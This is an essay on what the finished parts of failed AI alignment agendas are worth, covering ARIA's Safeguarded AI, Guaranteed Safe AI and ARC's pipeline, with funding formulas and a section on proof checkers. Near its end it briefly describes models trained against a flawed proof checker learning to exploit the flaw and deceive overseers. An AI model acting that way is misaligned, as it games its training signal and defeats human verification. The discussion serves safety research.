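# What the parts of an alignment agenda are worth if the whole agenda fails

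## Agendas that pay off only if every part works

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of this work belongs to agendas, which are long plans that set a goal, such as building an AI system with a proof that it is safe, and divide the work into parts. Some agendas reach their goal only if every part is completed and works with the others. Such an agenda can fail even when most of its parts are finished, and someone then has to decide what those parts are worth.

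In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, launched a programme that now has £59 million in backing, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted a "gatekeeper" around powerful AI agents, a system that would let an agent run, say, part of an electricity grid only after checking a proof that the agent would stay within agreed limits. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) divides the work into three parts. The first is a language for writing such proofs and a program for checking them. An AI system would submit its output to the checker and revise it until the checker accepted it. The second part is training AI systems simple enough to prove things about, and the third is getting the result into use at a real organisation. Dalrymple thought success in any one part would make the programme valuable,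 but that only success in all three would show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

Suppose ARIA's programme finishes its language and proof checker but nothing else. This is close to the actual situation, since ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025 and kept the tools. The language is largely a format for writing models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, theory teams define the language and other parts of the programme use it to produce those things. Without them there is no gatekeeper. Someone securing a cryptographic library might still want the proof checker, though they might already have a better one.

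### Terms

No settled vocabulary exists for this question, so a few terms need fixing.

- A *conjunctive agenda* is a research plan whose main payoff requires every one of its parts to succeed.
- A *component* is a tool, method, dataset or piece of software that an agenda produces on the way to its goal.
- The *full payoff* is the value obtained if the whole agenda succeeds.
- *Standalone value* is what one finished component is worth without the rest of its agenda.
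- *Fallback value* is the expected standalone value of all the finished components, counting only the cases where the agenda fails.

In ARIA's case, the full payoff was a safe way to use very powerful AI, and the proof checker is one component. The checker's value on its own depends on who else has a use for it. Fallback value is a forecast about the whole set of components, so a funder can estimate it with a short formula before anyone knows how the agenda turns out.

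### Guaranteed Safe AI

The gatekeeper plan belongs to a family of agendas that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named and defined. An AI system counts as "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, and producing one takes three parts:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It must give the verifier predictions to reason about, at a level of detail fine enough to express whatever the specification mentions.
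- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. It must give the verifier a claim exact enough to prove or refute.
- A verifier, which takes the AI system, the world model and the specification and returns a proof that the system complies, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not. Other people must be able to audit the result.

To prove that a household robot never injures anyone, the verifier needs a definition of injury, and that definition is meaningless unless the world model includes people who can get hurt. Errors in the world model also weaken the safety guarantee. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, a system has a flawless proof of safety relative to a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand,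 the guaranteed probability of safety over a thousand steps is about 37%.

The agenda needs every part to work, but it is more flexible about how each part is built. Dalrymple and colleagues describe many routes to a world model, from models that engineers write by hand to models that AI systems learn from data, and only one of them has to be adequate. They also grade each part on a ladder of rigour. The verifier's ladder runs from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Levels 4 and 5 are forms of fuzzing, in which a program automatically searches for inputs that make another program behave incorrectly. A verifier project that stalls at level 5 therefore falls short of what the agenda needs, but it does produce a fuzzer, a type of tool that software companies already use.

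The parts also depend on each other less when the task is modest. Without a world model, a verifier can still prove claims about how a program's outputs relate to its inputs, and those are the claims that matter for much ordinary software. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is translating a program from C into Rust with a proof that both versions do the same thing. The "world model" in that case is only some constraints on the inputs and an account of what an attacker can do. Another example is a computer with a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials. Work of this sort has begun at scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which did not require anyone to define harm. This is good evidence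 of demand for proof tools outside any safety plan, but weaker evidence that people will use a tool designed with gatekeepers in mind.

### The Alignment Research Center's pipeline

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, starts from a different difficulty. A model might do something catastrophic so rarely that no affordable number of tests would ever show it. ARC wants to calculate the probability of such behaviour from the model's internal workings, and then train the model until the figure is acceptably small. ARC's 2026 overview, in which one researcher speaks for himself and not for the organisation, lists the ingredients:

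1. Mechanistic estimators. These take a description of a computation, such as the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), and estimate some property of its behaviour without extrapolating from sampled inputs and outputs.
2. Tools that find structure in the weights as training puts it there, and turn it into "advice" that makes the estimators more accurate.
3. A treatment of real input data. The estimators need a description of the inputs a model will meet, and for a chatbot nobody has one, only a large pile of examples.
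4. Something to align to: a mathematically well-defined function that scores outputs, or states of the world, as better or worse. It tells the estimator which quantity to estimate.
5. Optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. ARC has mostly put it on the back burner.

The estimators are the central part of the pipeline, and all the other parts feed into them. They are also the furthest along. For the multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than running the network on a sample of them. But the algorithm's accuracy holds on average over random weights, and the weights of a trained network are far from random. Training may have produced a network that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. The pipeline therefore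 needs the structure-finding tools, and ARC says that in this area it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

ARC wants these tools to monitor training as it happens because studying the finished network might be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer of the finished code learns anything beyond what the program outputs, and a network's weights might hide an algorithm in the same way. This limits the tools' standalone value, because an outside auditor who receives only the finished model has little use for a tool that must run during training.

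Work on handling real data is at an earlier stage, though ARC now regards it as a series of bounded technical questions. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. Estimating the centre from the examples and then calculating the model's average output over the whole curve gives a smaller error than averaging the model's outputs on the same examples. According to the overview, the scoring function is the most neglected ingredient.

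If outsiders can build a component without learning the agenda, they can probably use it without the agenda too. ARC can give estimator problems to academics in other fields, each working on the kind of function they know best, but the work on real data still requires too much background to hand over. This doesn't settle whether the pipeline will work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC theorist who spent a little more than a year there explains how they became sceptical; the 2026 overview responds that much of what ARC now considers central came later.

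### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into small questions that people or AI systems can answer and check separately. The nonprofit Ought ran experiments on it from the late 2010s. It could help with alignment because a person who can't judge an AI system's answer to a hard question may still be able to judge each small step towards it.

The method splits a question into smaller ones, answers them, and recombines the answers. Suppose the question is whether a medical review is right that a drug works. The smaller questions, such as "did this trial assign patients at random?", must each be answerable by someone who hasn't read everything else, and together they must cover everything the verdict depends on. The answers must be accurate and include any doubts. Recombining them requires weighing them against each other and noticing when two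 conflict. If a verdict depends on twenty small answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all twenty will be right only about 36% of the time, so the method also needs some way to catch errors as the answers are combined.

The deeper worry is that some questions may be impossible to split, because answering them takes an insight that comes only from considering the whole problem at once. A plan to supervise very capable AI through factored cognition works only if the hardest questions can be split, but a dataset of easier questions that were split well could be useful even if the hardest ones can't.

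### Three ways to fail

An agenda that needs every part to work can fail because one part proves impossible, because the work finishes too late, or because nobody adopts the result. Dalrymple anticipated most of these failures in 2024 by listing the doubts that ARIA's programme had to answer: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that provably safe systems could not compete economically, and that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway. The plan also had a deadline, since it assumed the work could make superhuman AI safe to use in under fifteen years. Any account of what would survive each kind of failure is an inference from how the parts depend on one another.

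How much of an agenda remains useful when one part proves impossible depends on which part it is. If ARC never finds a satisfactory scoring function for good and bad outcomes, its estimators lose their most ambitious use, but they could still estimate something narrower, such as how often a model produces one particular forbidden output. If the structure-finding tools prove impossible, however, the estimators work only on networks with random weights, which hardly anyone deploys. Which part fails also matters in Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is a vague term, and that measurable stand-ins for it tend to break down once an AI system optimises for them. If nobody ever writes an adequate general specification, the verifier can still check login systems and program translations, and a good model of an electricity grid still predicts how the grid behaves.

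A plan can fail even if all its parts work, because powerful AI may be in wide use before the safeguard is ready, or someone else may have already supplied what the plan was building. Components that do a job general-purpose AI has learned to do then lose most of their value, while components that general-purpose AI can use may become more valuable. For example, Dalrymple argued in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that models better at proving things would make the proof tools more valuable. He also expected ordinary AI progress to deliver the capabilities that ARIA's machine-learning teams were to develop. Datasets of decomposed questions seem more likely to lose value, because human examples are less useful to a model that already splits questions well by itself.

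An agenda that fails for lack of adoption leaves the most behind, since in the extreme case every component exists and works. It loses the value that depended on many parties joining in. Dalrymple hoped that ARIA's proof platform would one day let rival developers check each other's AI systems against internationally agreed rules. That use requires the rivals to agree. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely by May 2026. A company can run the same checker on its own firewall without anyone else's agreement. However, whatever put people off the whole system may also put them off its parts. If writing formal specifications costs too much for a grid operator, it may also cost too much for the firewall company.

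### Lessons and people

A failed agenda also leaves lessons, such as which approaches do not work and why, and trained people who take their skills to other projects. Both can be worth more than any piece of software. But they help little in choosing between agendas, because nearly all serious research produces them, even research that never finishes a usable part. Components vary far more between agendas, and outsiders can use them without knowing their original purpose, so the discussion below covers only components.

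## How to calculate what is left when an agenda fails

The expected value of a conjunctive agenda has three terms:

V = P·W + F − C

P is the chance that every part succeeds, W is the full payoff, and C is the expected cost. F is the fallback value, which is a sum over the components:

F = sum of [P(component finished and agenda fails) × standalone value × (1 − replaceability)]

Replaceability is the chance that someone else would have supplied the same component anyway.

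W should include everything that success brings, even the ordinary commercial uses of the components. F counts only the cases where the agenda fails, so no value is counted twice. The probability in F is the chance that the component is finished but the agenda fails. Since the agenda can't succeed without the component, this equals the chance of finishing the component minus P.

Every term needs the same unit, which is awkward when W is the value of a safe way to use superhuman AI and the standalone value is that of a better firewall. An estimate of W could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The formula can't correct a bad estimate, but it shows which estimates the decision depends on.

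### A worked example

Suppose an agenda has four parts with independent outcomes. Each part costs 2.5 and has a 0.5 chance of success. The full payoff is 100, and each finished part is worth 3 on its own. The units could be millions of pounds.

If a funder pays for all four parts at once, the cost is 10. P is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so P·W is 6.25. Without fallback value, the funder loses 3.75 on average. The chance that a given part is finished but the agenda fails is 0.5 − 0.0625, or 0.4375. Each such part is worth 3 if nobody else would have made it, so F is 4 × 3 × 0.4375, or 5.25. With F included, the funder gains 1.5 on average, so the agenda is worth funding.

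Fallback value changes the decision here only because P·W and C are fairly close. If W were 1,000, P·W would be 62.5 and F would hardly matter. If W were 50, the agenda would be a net loss even with F. If each part's chance of success were 0.3, F would be about four times as large as P·W, but the total would drop to −5.7. At the original chance of success, each part costs 2.5 and returns 1.5 on average, so fallback value can cover only part of the agenda's cost, and the full payoff has to cover the rest.

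### Replaceability

If each component has a replaceability of 0.6, F falls from 5.25 to 2.1 and the agenda's net value falls to −1.65. The net value is negative whenever replaceability is above about 0.29, so the decision can depend on a number that nobody observes directly.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, relied heavily on the idea in its early years and later partly withdrew it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it, so the surgeon's impact is less than 100 lives. The mistake was to conclude that the impact is almost zero, because an employer may find no suitable substitute, the top candidate may be much better than the next one, and the person who would have taken the job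 is free to do something else useful.

These points apply fairly well to components. A rival proof checker might never appear, or it might be worse. If an agenda supplies the checker first, the people who would have built the rival can work on something else, and their new project counts as part of the agenda's contribution. A single replaceability figure leaves out these effects, so it probably understates what the agenda contributed.

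Timing also matters, because someone else would often have supplied the component later. If a tool stays useful for ten years and a rival would have arrived after four, the agenda added four years of use out of ten, which is equivalent to a replaceability of 0.6 (assuming equal use each year). Cotton-Barratt argues in a series of posts on prioritising research that the estimate requires comparing what would happen with and without the extra investment. Strictly, the same comparison applies to the full payoff, W, because another group might have made powerful AI safe by a different route. A funder who discounts the components for replaceability but not W is biased towards the whole agenda.

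### Paying for one part at a time

The funder could also pay for the parts in sequence and stop at the first failure. It always pays 2.5 for the first part, pays 2.5 for the second only if the first works, and so on. The expected cost is 2.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), or 4.69, less than half the 10 it would pay to fund everything at once. P·W is still 6.25.

This leaves fewer components behind. Half the time the first part fails and nothing is left. The funder gets one orphaned component a quarter of the time, two an eighth of the time and three a sixteenth of the time. The average is 0.69 components, against 1.75 when the parts run in parallel. F is therefore only 2.06 at zero replaceability, but the net value rises to +3.6.

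| How the funder pays | Replaceability | P·W | F | C | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, ignoring F | – | 6.25 | – | 10 | −3.75 |
| All at once | 0 | 6.25 | 5.25 | 10 | +1.5 |
| All at once | 0.6 | 6.25 | 2.1 | 10 | −1.65 |
| In sequence | 0 | 6.25 | 2.06 | 4.69 | +3.6 |
| In sequence | 0.6 | 6.25 | 0.83 | 4.69 | +2.4 |

Funding the parts one at a time and stopping at the first failure leaves less behind than funding them all at once, but it is worth more overall. Once one part has failed, the full payoff is gone, and each remaining part costs 2.5 for an expected return of 1.5. The funder should continue only with parts that would be worth paying for if the agenda had never existed. Even if the parts are worth nothing on their own, funding them in sequence nets +1.6, slightly more than parallel funding with fallback value included. A funder who worries about being left with nothing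 may do better by changing the schedule than by looking for parts that are useful outside the agenda.

In *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, Coolen, Wei and colleagues model an R&D project whose modules must all succeed. The expected profit is the payoff times the chance that all the modules succeed, minus the cost of each activity weighted by the chance of reaching it. This is the sequential calculation above with F set to zero, since their project pays nothing until it is complete. They also allow several attempts at one module, which succeeds if any attempt does. Second attempts can matter far more than fallback value. If the funder in the example can try each part once more after a failure, at the same price and odds, each part's chance rises to 0.75, P rises to 0.32, and the net value is nearly 24. However, Coolen and colleagues assume independent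 outcomes, and a second attempt has no chance if the first failed because what the part attempts is impossible.

Funding the parts in sequence also takes longer. If each part takes a year, the agenda finishes after four years instead of one. In the example, parallel funding becomes the better choice again if the delay cuts the full payoff below 66. For an agenda with a deadline, losing a third of the payoff to a three-year delay seems quite plausible. Operations researchers have studied this trade-off for R&D in general. *Managing Technology Risk in R&D Project Planning* (Crama, De Reyck and colleagues, 2007) sets out the advantages and disadvantages of running activities in parallel when any one failure ends the project. *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (De Reyck and Leus, 2008) proves that finding the best schedule is NP-hard when money received later counts for less, so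 no quick method is known that works in every case.

### Which part to try first

The best order for the parts is simpler to work out, at least when any order is possible and no part has standalone value. *Sequential testing problem* (2025) explains that if a system needs every component, the cheapest way to find out whether it works is to test the components in increasing order of cost divided by failure probability. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), several researchers reached this rule independently in the 1960s while working on different problems. For an agenda, it means starting with parts that are cheap and likely to fail. P·W is the same in any order, so the order that minimises expected cost also maximises net value.

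Fallback value changes the answer. The rule still holds, but the funder must first subtract from each part's cost what the part can be expected to return on its own. The ratio becomes:

(cost − chance of success × standalone value × (1 − replaceability)) ÷ chance of failure

Suppose an agenda has two parts, each costing 2.5 and worth 3 on its own. The safer part has a 0.8 chance of success and the riskier part has a 0.2 chance. Without fallback value, the ratios are 12.5 for the safer part and 3.1 for the riskier part, so the riskier part goes first because its ratio is lower. If fallback value is counted and replaceability is zero, the ratios are 0.5 and 2.4, so the safer part goes first. If replaceability is 0.6, the riskier part goes first again.

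A research team that expects others to use its easy components has a legitimate reason to put off the hardest part. But that reason depends on the team's own estimate of replaceability, which may be biased because the team would usually prefer to start with the easy part anyway.

### Stopping rules for staged research

*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives the best-known economic model of this kind of project. A project passes through stages in a fixed order. Each stage costs money and reveals something about how large the final benefit will be, and the funder can stop at any point. The project yields its benefit only if every stage is completed. If the work stops early, there is "nothing to show" for the money already spent, so F, as defined above, is zero by assumption.

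Their main theorem gives an exact rule for when to continue. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, a measure of how far the actual benefit is likely to be from μ. Let Y be a bell-curve random variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The funder should continue if C is no greater than the average value of Y among the cases where Y is at least μ.

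The rule can favor continuing a project even when its expected benefit is less than its remaining cost. With 10 left to spend and a standard deviation of 10, a project is worth continuing if its expected benefit is above about 3. If the standard deviation is 20, the threshold drops to about −10. Funding a project with a negative expected benefit can make sense because the funder is buying information and can stop if the results are poor, without having to accept a negative benefit. For the same reason, Roberts and Weitzman put the stages that give the most information per unit of cost first, if the order can be chosen.

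The exact formula rests on assumptions that fit alignment agendas poorly. Roberts and Weitzman assume that uncertainty about the benefit shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost and that beliefs change gradually. But in the four-part example, the first result either doubles the expected full payoff from 6.25 to 12.5 or reduces it to zero. Roberts and Weitzman say that such sudden breakthroughs and setbacks fall outside their analysis. They also treat a project in isolation from the rest of the economy, which is hard to defend when progress elsewhere in AI can supply a component or make the whole plan obsolete. Even when these assumptions fail, the option to stop makes uncertain projects more attractive, as the four-part example shows without assuming a bell curve.

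Roberts and Weitzman describe a second type of project, called "two-sided", in which the stages only provide information and the funder can take the benefit at any time. For example, a company running market research can launch its product whenever it likes. They add that most real projects contain stages of both types. An agenda with useful components doesn't quite match either type or a mixture of them, because stopping early brings a different and much smaller benefit than the one the agenda was meant to produce.

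### Salvage value

Finance has models for valuing what remains when a project fails. A company that can sell off a failing project holds an *abandonment option*, and the price it would get is the *salvage value*. This option resembles an American put, a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a set price at any time before the contract expires. NYU Stern's *Valuing an Option to Abandon* gives the example of a property partnership in which Disney expects cash flows worth $254 million today, only $4 million more than the investment costs. If Disney can sell its share back for $150 million at any time in the next five years, the investment is worth more, because Disney would lose less in the worst outcomes.

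The salvage value can vary. Myers and Majd (1990), in *Abandonment value and project life*, valued the option to abandon a project permanently, both with a constant salvage value and with one that varies at random. Berger, Ofek and Swary (1995), in *Investor Valuation of the Abandonment Option*, predicted that assets that suit many kinds of user should give more abandonment value than specialised ones, which bears directly on research components. Clark, Gadad and Rousseau, in a paper also titled *Investor Valuation of the Abandonment Option*, report that Berger and colleagues found strong evidence that investors take the option into account when they price a company's shares. Clark and colleagues studied asset sales by 144 British firms and found that investors there priced the option too, but imperfectly, since buyer and seller usually negotiate the sale price in private.

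Much of this mathematics does not apply to research components. The put-option model assumes that a company must give up the project to receive its salvage value, but a research team can publish its proof checker and carry on with the agenda. The finished software has the same standalone value either way, so that value is not a reason to stop or to continue. Once a component is finished, the team should decide whether to continue based on what the remaining parts would add.

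Option pricing also requires a traded underlying asset, because the standard derivation combines the option with that asset so that their risks cancel out. This makes sense for shares, but a research component such as an anomaly detector isn't traded. Researchers in this field have long asked which assumptions hold outside financial markets, and *Real Options Analysis* examines this question for each of the main methods. For research components, the formula with F is probably the better tool, since its result isn't meant to be a market price.

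Still, the simple formula leaves out one result from the finance models. In Clark and colleagues' model, the project's value and its salvage value can move together. The more closely they do, the less the option to abandon is worth, because the salvage value tends to be low when the company needs it.

### Adjusting the standalone value

The same thing can happen to an agenda. F should use the component's standalone value after the agenda has failed, which can be well below its value today. Suppose that in half the cases where a component is finished and the agenda fails, whatever caused the agenda to fail also deters other users. The component is then worth 1 in those cases and still 3 in the rest, for an average of 2. F drops from 5.25 to 3.5, and the four-part agenda with parallel funding goes from +1.5 to −0.25.

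Fallback value also depends on whether the parts can fail separately. If all four parts depend on one underlying idea and succeed or fail together, P rises to 0.5, which raises the expected value of the full payoff. But F is then zero, because no part is finished if the agenda fails.

Standalone value also changes with time. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which Dalrymple had planned to award £18 million to a nonprofit. In ARIA's interview he recalled that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no team for the next phase. In the formula, faster progress raised that part's replaceability and shortened how long a specialised system would have been useful.

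Slow schedules lose the most value to decay. Suppose each part takes a year and standalone values halve every year from the start. If the parts are done in sequence, a component worth 3 at the outset is worth 1.5 if it is finished first and about 0.19 if it is finished fourth. F for the sequence falls from 2.06 to 0.82. Sequential funding is still the better option in the example, because most of its advantage was lower cost. But tools that AI systems can use may not lose value at all, so it would be a mistake to apply a single decay rate to all components.

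The standalone value can also be negative. ARIA plans to release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple said in the interview that leading AI companies could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. He called this a "win-win", but someone who thinks AI capabilities are already advancing too fast might consider the improvement harmful. More generally, Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows that speeding up progress can do net harm if it also brings forward a catastrophe that progress makes possible. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, warned that its estimate of the returns to R&D leaves out such risks, and that for certain types of research the risks may significantly outweigh the benefits.

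If one of the four components in the parallel example is worth −3 instead of 3, F falls to 2.6 and the net value to −1.1. A team that can foresee the harm can keep the component private, so the loss is largest for programmes that promise in advance to publish everything. The formula reduces harms for replaceability just as it reduces benefits, but 80,000 Hours advises caution here. A large harm is still large when halved, and most non-consequentialist moral theories hold that harming someone is wrong even if somebody else would have done it anyway.

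The formula gives a value of zero to parts that nobody finishes, which is often about right. A proof checker that sometimes accepts false proofs is of little use, and so is a dataset with half its labels missing. Other parts are still somewhat useful when unfinished, so the formula should give them part of their full value.

The funder does, however, have to decide whether to finish parts that are already under way. Suppose all four parts are running in parallel and one fails when the others are halfway through. Finishing each of the others will cost another 1.25. If each still has a 0.5 chance of working, it returns 1.5 on average, so the funder should pay to finish it, even though that return would not have justified starting it. If replaceability is 0.6, the expected return is only 0.6, and the funder should stop all three, even though the money already spent will have bought nothing.

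## Autoformalization and proof tools

Tools for writing and checking proofs are worth a lot on their own, but most add little to a safety agenda's fallback value because AI companies and mathematicians were building them anyway. The likely exceptions are tools for describing physical systems and tools for checking that a formal statement matches what someone meant.

### From a claim to a checked proof

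Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Getting a computer to check a proof of it takes four steps:

1. A person states the claim in ordinary language.
2. A person or an AI system translates the claim into a formal language. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. The Lean version amounts to "for all natural numbers a and b, if Even a and Even b, then Even (a + b)". Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, defines "Even" exactly: a number is even if it equals r + r for some r.
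3. A person or an AI system searches for a proof. An AI system usually writes an attempt, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. Here the proof is short: if a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s).
4. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against the basic rules of logic and accepts or rejects the proof. People have to trust the kernel, but they don't have to trust whoever or whatever found the proof.

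Autoformalization, in the narrow sense, is the translation in step 2. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for an AI system that reads a whole paper and writes the formal proof. Such a system can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems already in Mathlib, so it rarely has to start from scratch.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel gives no protection against a bad translation. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a case in which the AI model GPT-4 wrote a formal specification, a mathematically exact statement of what a program must do. The program was supposed to find the elements that two lists have in common. The specification had two conditions:

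- Every element of the result appears in both lists.
- No element appears in the result twice.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no elements that could break either condition. This is easy to prove, even though the program is wrong. Given [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it should return [2, 3]. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong". The fix is to require that an element appears in the result if *and only if* it appears in both lists.

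A proof checker can't catch this mistake because it receives only the program, the specification and the proof. It can correctly confirm that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification matches what the user wanted. Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. The same thing could happen to a gatekeeper for an electricity grid. If the specification requires only that no power line is overloaded, a controller that switches the whole grid off provably meets it.

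Some bad translations do get noticed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody will ever prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. Attempts to prove a statement that is too strong tend to fail in this way, but a statement that is too weak can still be proved. This matters most when one AI system writes both the statement and the proof, because weak statements are easier to prove.

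One partial remedy is to corrupt a correct output and check whether the specification rejects it. Replacing [2, 3] with an empty list would have exposed the weak specification. Another is to ask the user about cases where the request is ambiguous. TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri describes, finds inputs for which several candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

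Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a long, intricate proof, but also warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. But some statements are long. Axiom, an AI company, announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

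### What a gatekeeper needs and a mathematician doesn't

Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has argued that the agenda needs no new AI capabilities beyond further progress in theorem proving, autoformalization and the automatic writing of verified software. Much of that progress has now happened, but the agenda still lacks the world models it needs, which theorem provers do not supply.

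Claims about physical systems are usually harder to formalize than mathematical ones. Stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean requires a definition of the zeta function, which is exact, while stating that a controller keeps an electricity grid stable requires a description of generators, power lines, weather and demand. Mathlib has nothing on how a wind farm behaves. An AI system that formalizes a mathematics paper also starts from a detailed written argument, which doesn't exist for most physical systems.

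Ammann writes that ARIA's theory teams are looking for one underlying language in which people can express and combine different kinds of model. Engineers already have many modelling languages, such as differential equations for continuous change and Petri nets for processes that run side by side, but a real power grid mixes continuous physics, digital control, random events and sometimes neural networks. A specification in the new language might put an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. The language also has to handle cases where people have no sound basis for assigning a probability.

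A proof tool that falls well short of what a gatekeeper requires could still be useful to many people on its own. Mathematicians need exact definitions, which Mathlib mostly has, and much ordinary software can be verified without a world model.

### Machine-checked results in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

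The certification shows how people can avoid proving the wrong statement. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described how it was written, before this proof existed. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

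Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted the shorter version after a five-hour run. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the theorem was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein's guide to the original proof, a 265-page draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them outright.

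Proofs on this scale were new in 2026. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and half a million lines. In September, an AI model at Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and over 13 million lines, though line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, as the shortened Riemann proof shows. The same month, OpenAI announced, with a Lean proof, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that a rival group working on the problem also used Lean.

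Ordinary mathematicians use these tools too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own papers.

### Training AI on checked proofs

AI companies also use proof checkers in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Scores for a chatbot's answers often come from human raters, or from a second model that predicts their ratings, and both make mistakes. A proof checker can score any number of proofs without human help. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calls this a much stronger signal and compares it to compiling code and running tests.

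Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The following year a system from the startup Harmonic reached gold. In January 2026 Axiom's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition. These scores impressed people at the time, but research results from 2026 have surpassed them.

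A flawed checker makes a bad training signal because training will also reward a model for exploiting the flaw. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any statement, true or false. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* warns that models trained against an imperfect checker and its human overseers could become extremely good at deceiving people. Its two authors have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will get past expert scrutiny for at least 48 hours within a year. Running several checkers, as volunteers did for the Riemann proof, makes it harder for a flawed proof to pass but doesn't rule it out, and none of them would detect a subtle error in how the statement was formalized.

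### Who built the tools

The Lean FRO, a nonprofit that de Moura co-founded in 2023 to develop Lean, publishes a list of its supporters and a history of the language. These and the other records of who did the work show very little money from AI safety funders.

| Tool or result | Who built it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | De Moura at Microsoft, later the Lean FRO | Microsoft at first; later Amazon, Harmonic, the financier Alex Gerko, and the Sloan and Simons foundations, among others |
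| Mathlib | More than 700 contributors | Gerko gave $5 million in 2025 for an initiative to support it; many contributors had other funding |
| Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis | Loeffler and Stoll | European Research Council (Loeffler's part) |
| Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic staff and AI models | Anthropic |
| Common modelling language for physical systems | ARIA's theory teams | ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme |

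Only the last row is clearly safety funding. Anthropic does a lot of safety research, but it is also a commercial AI developer with other reasons to want models that are good at mathematics.

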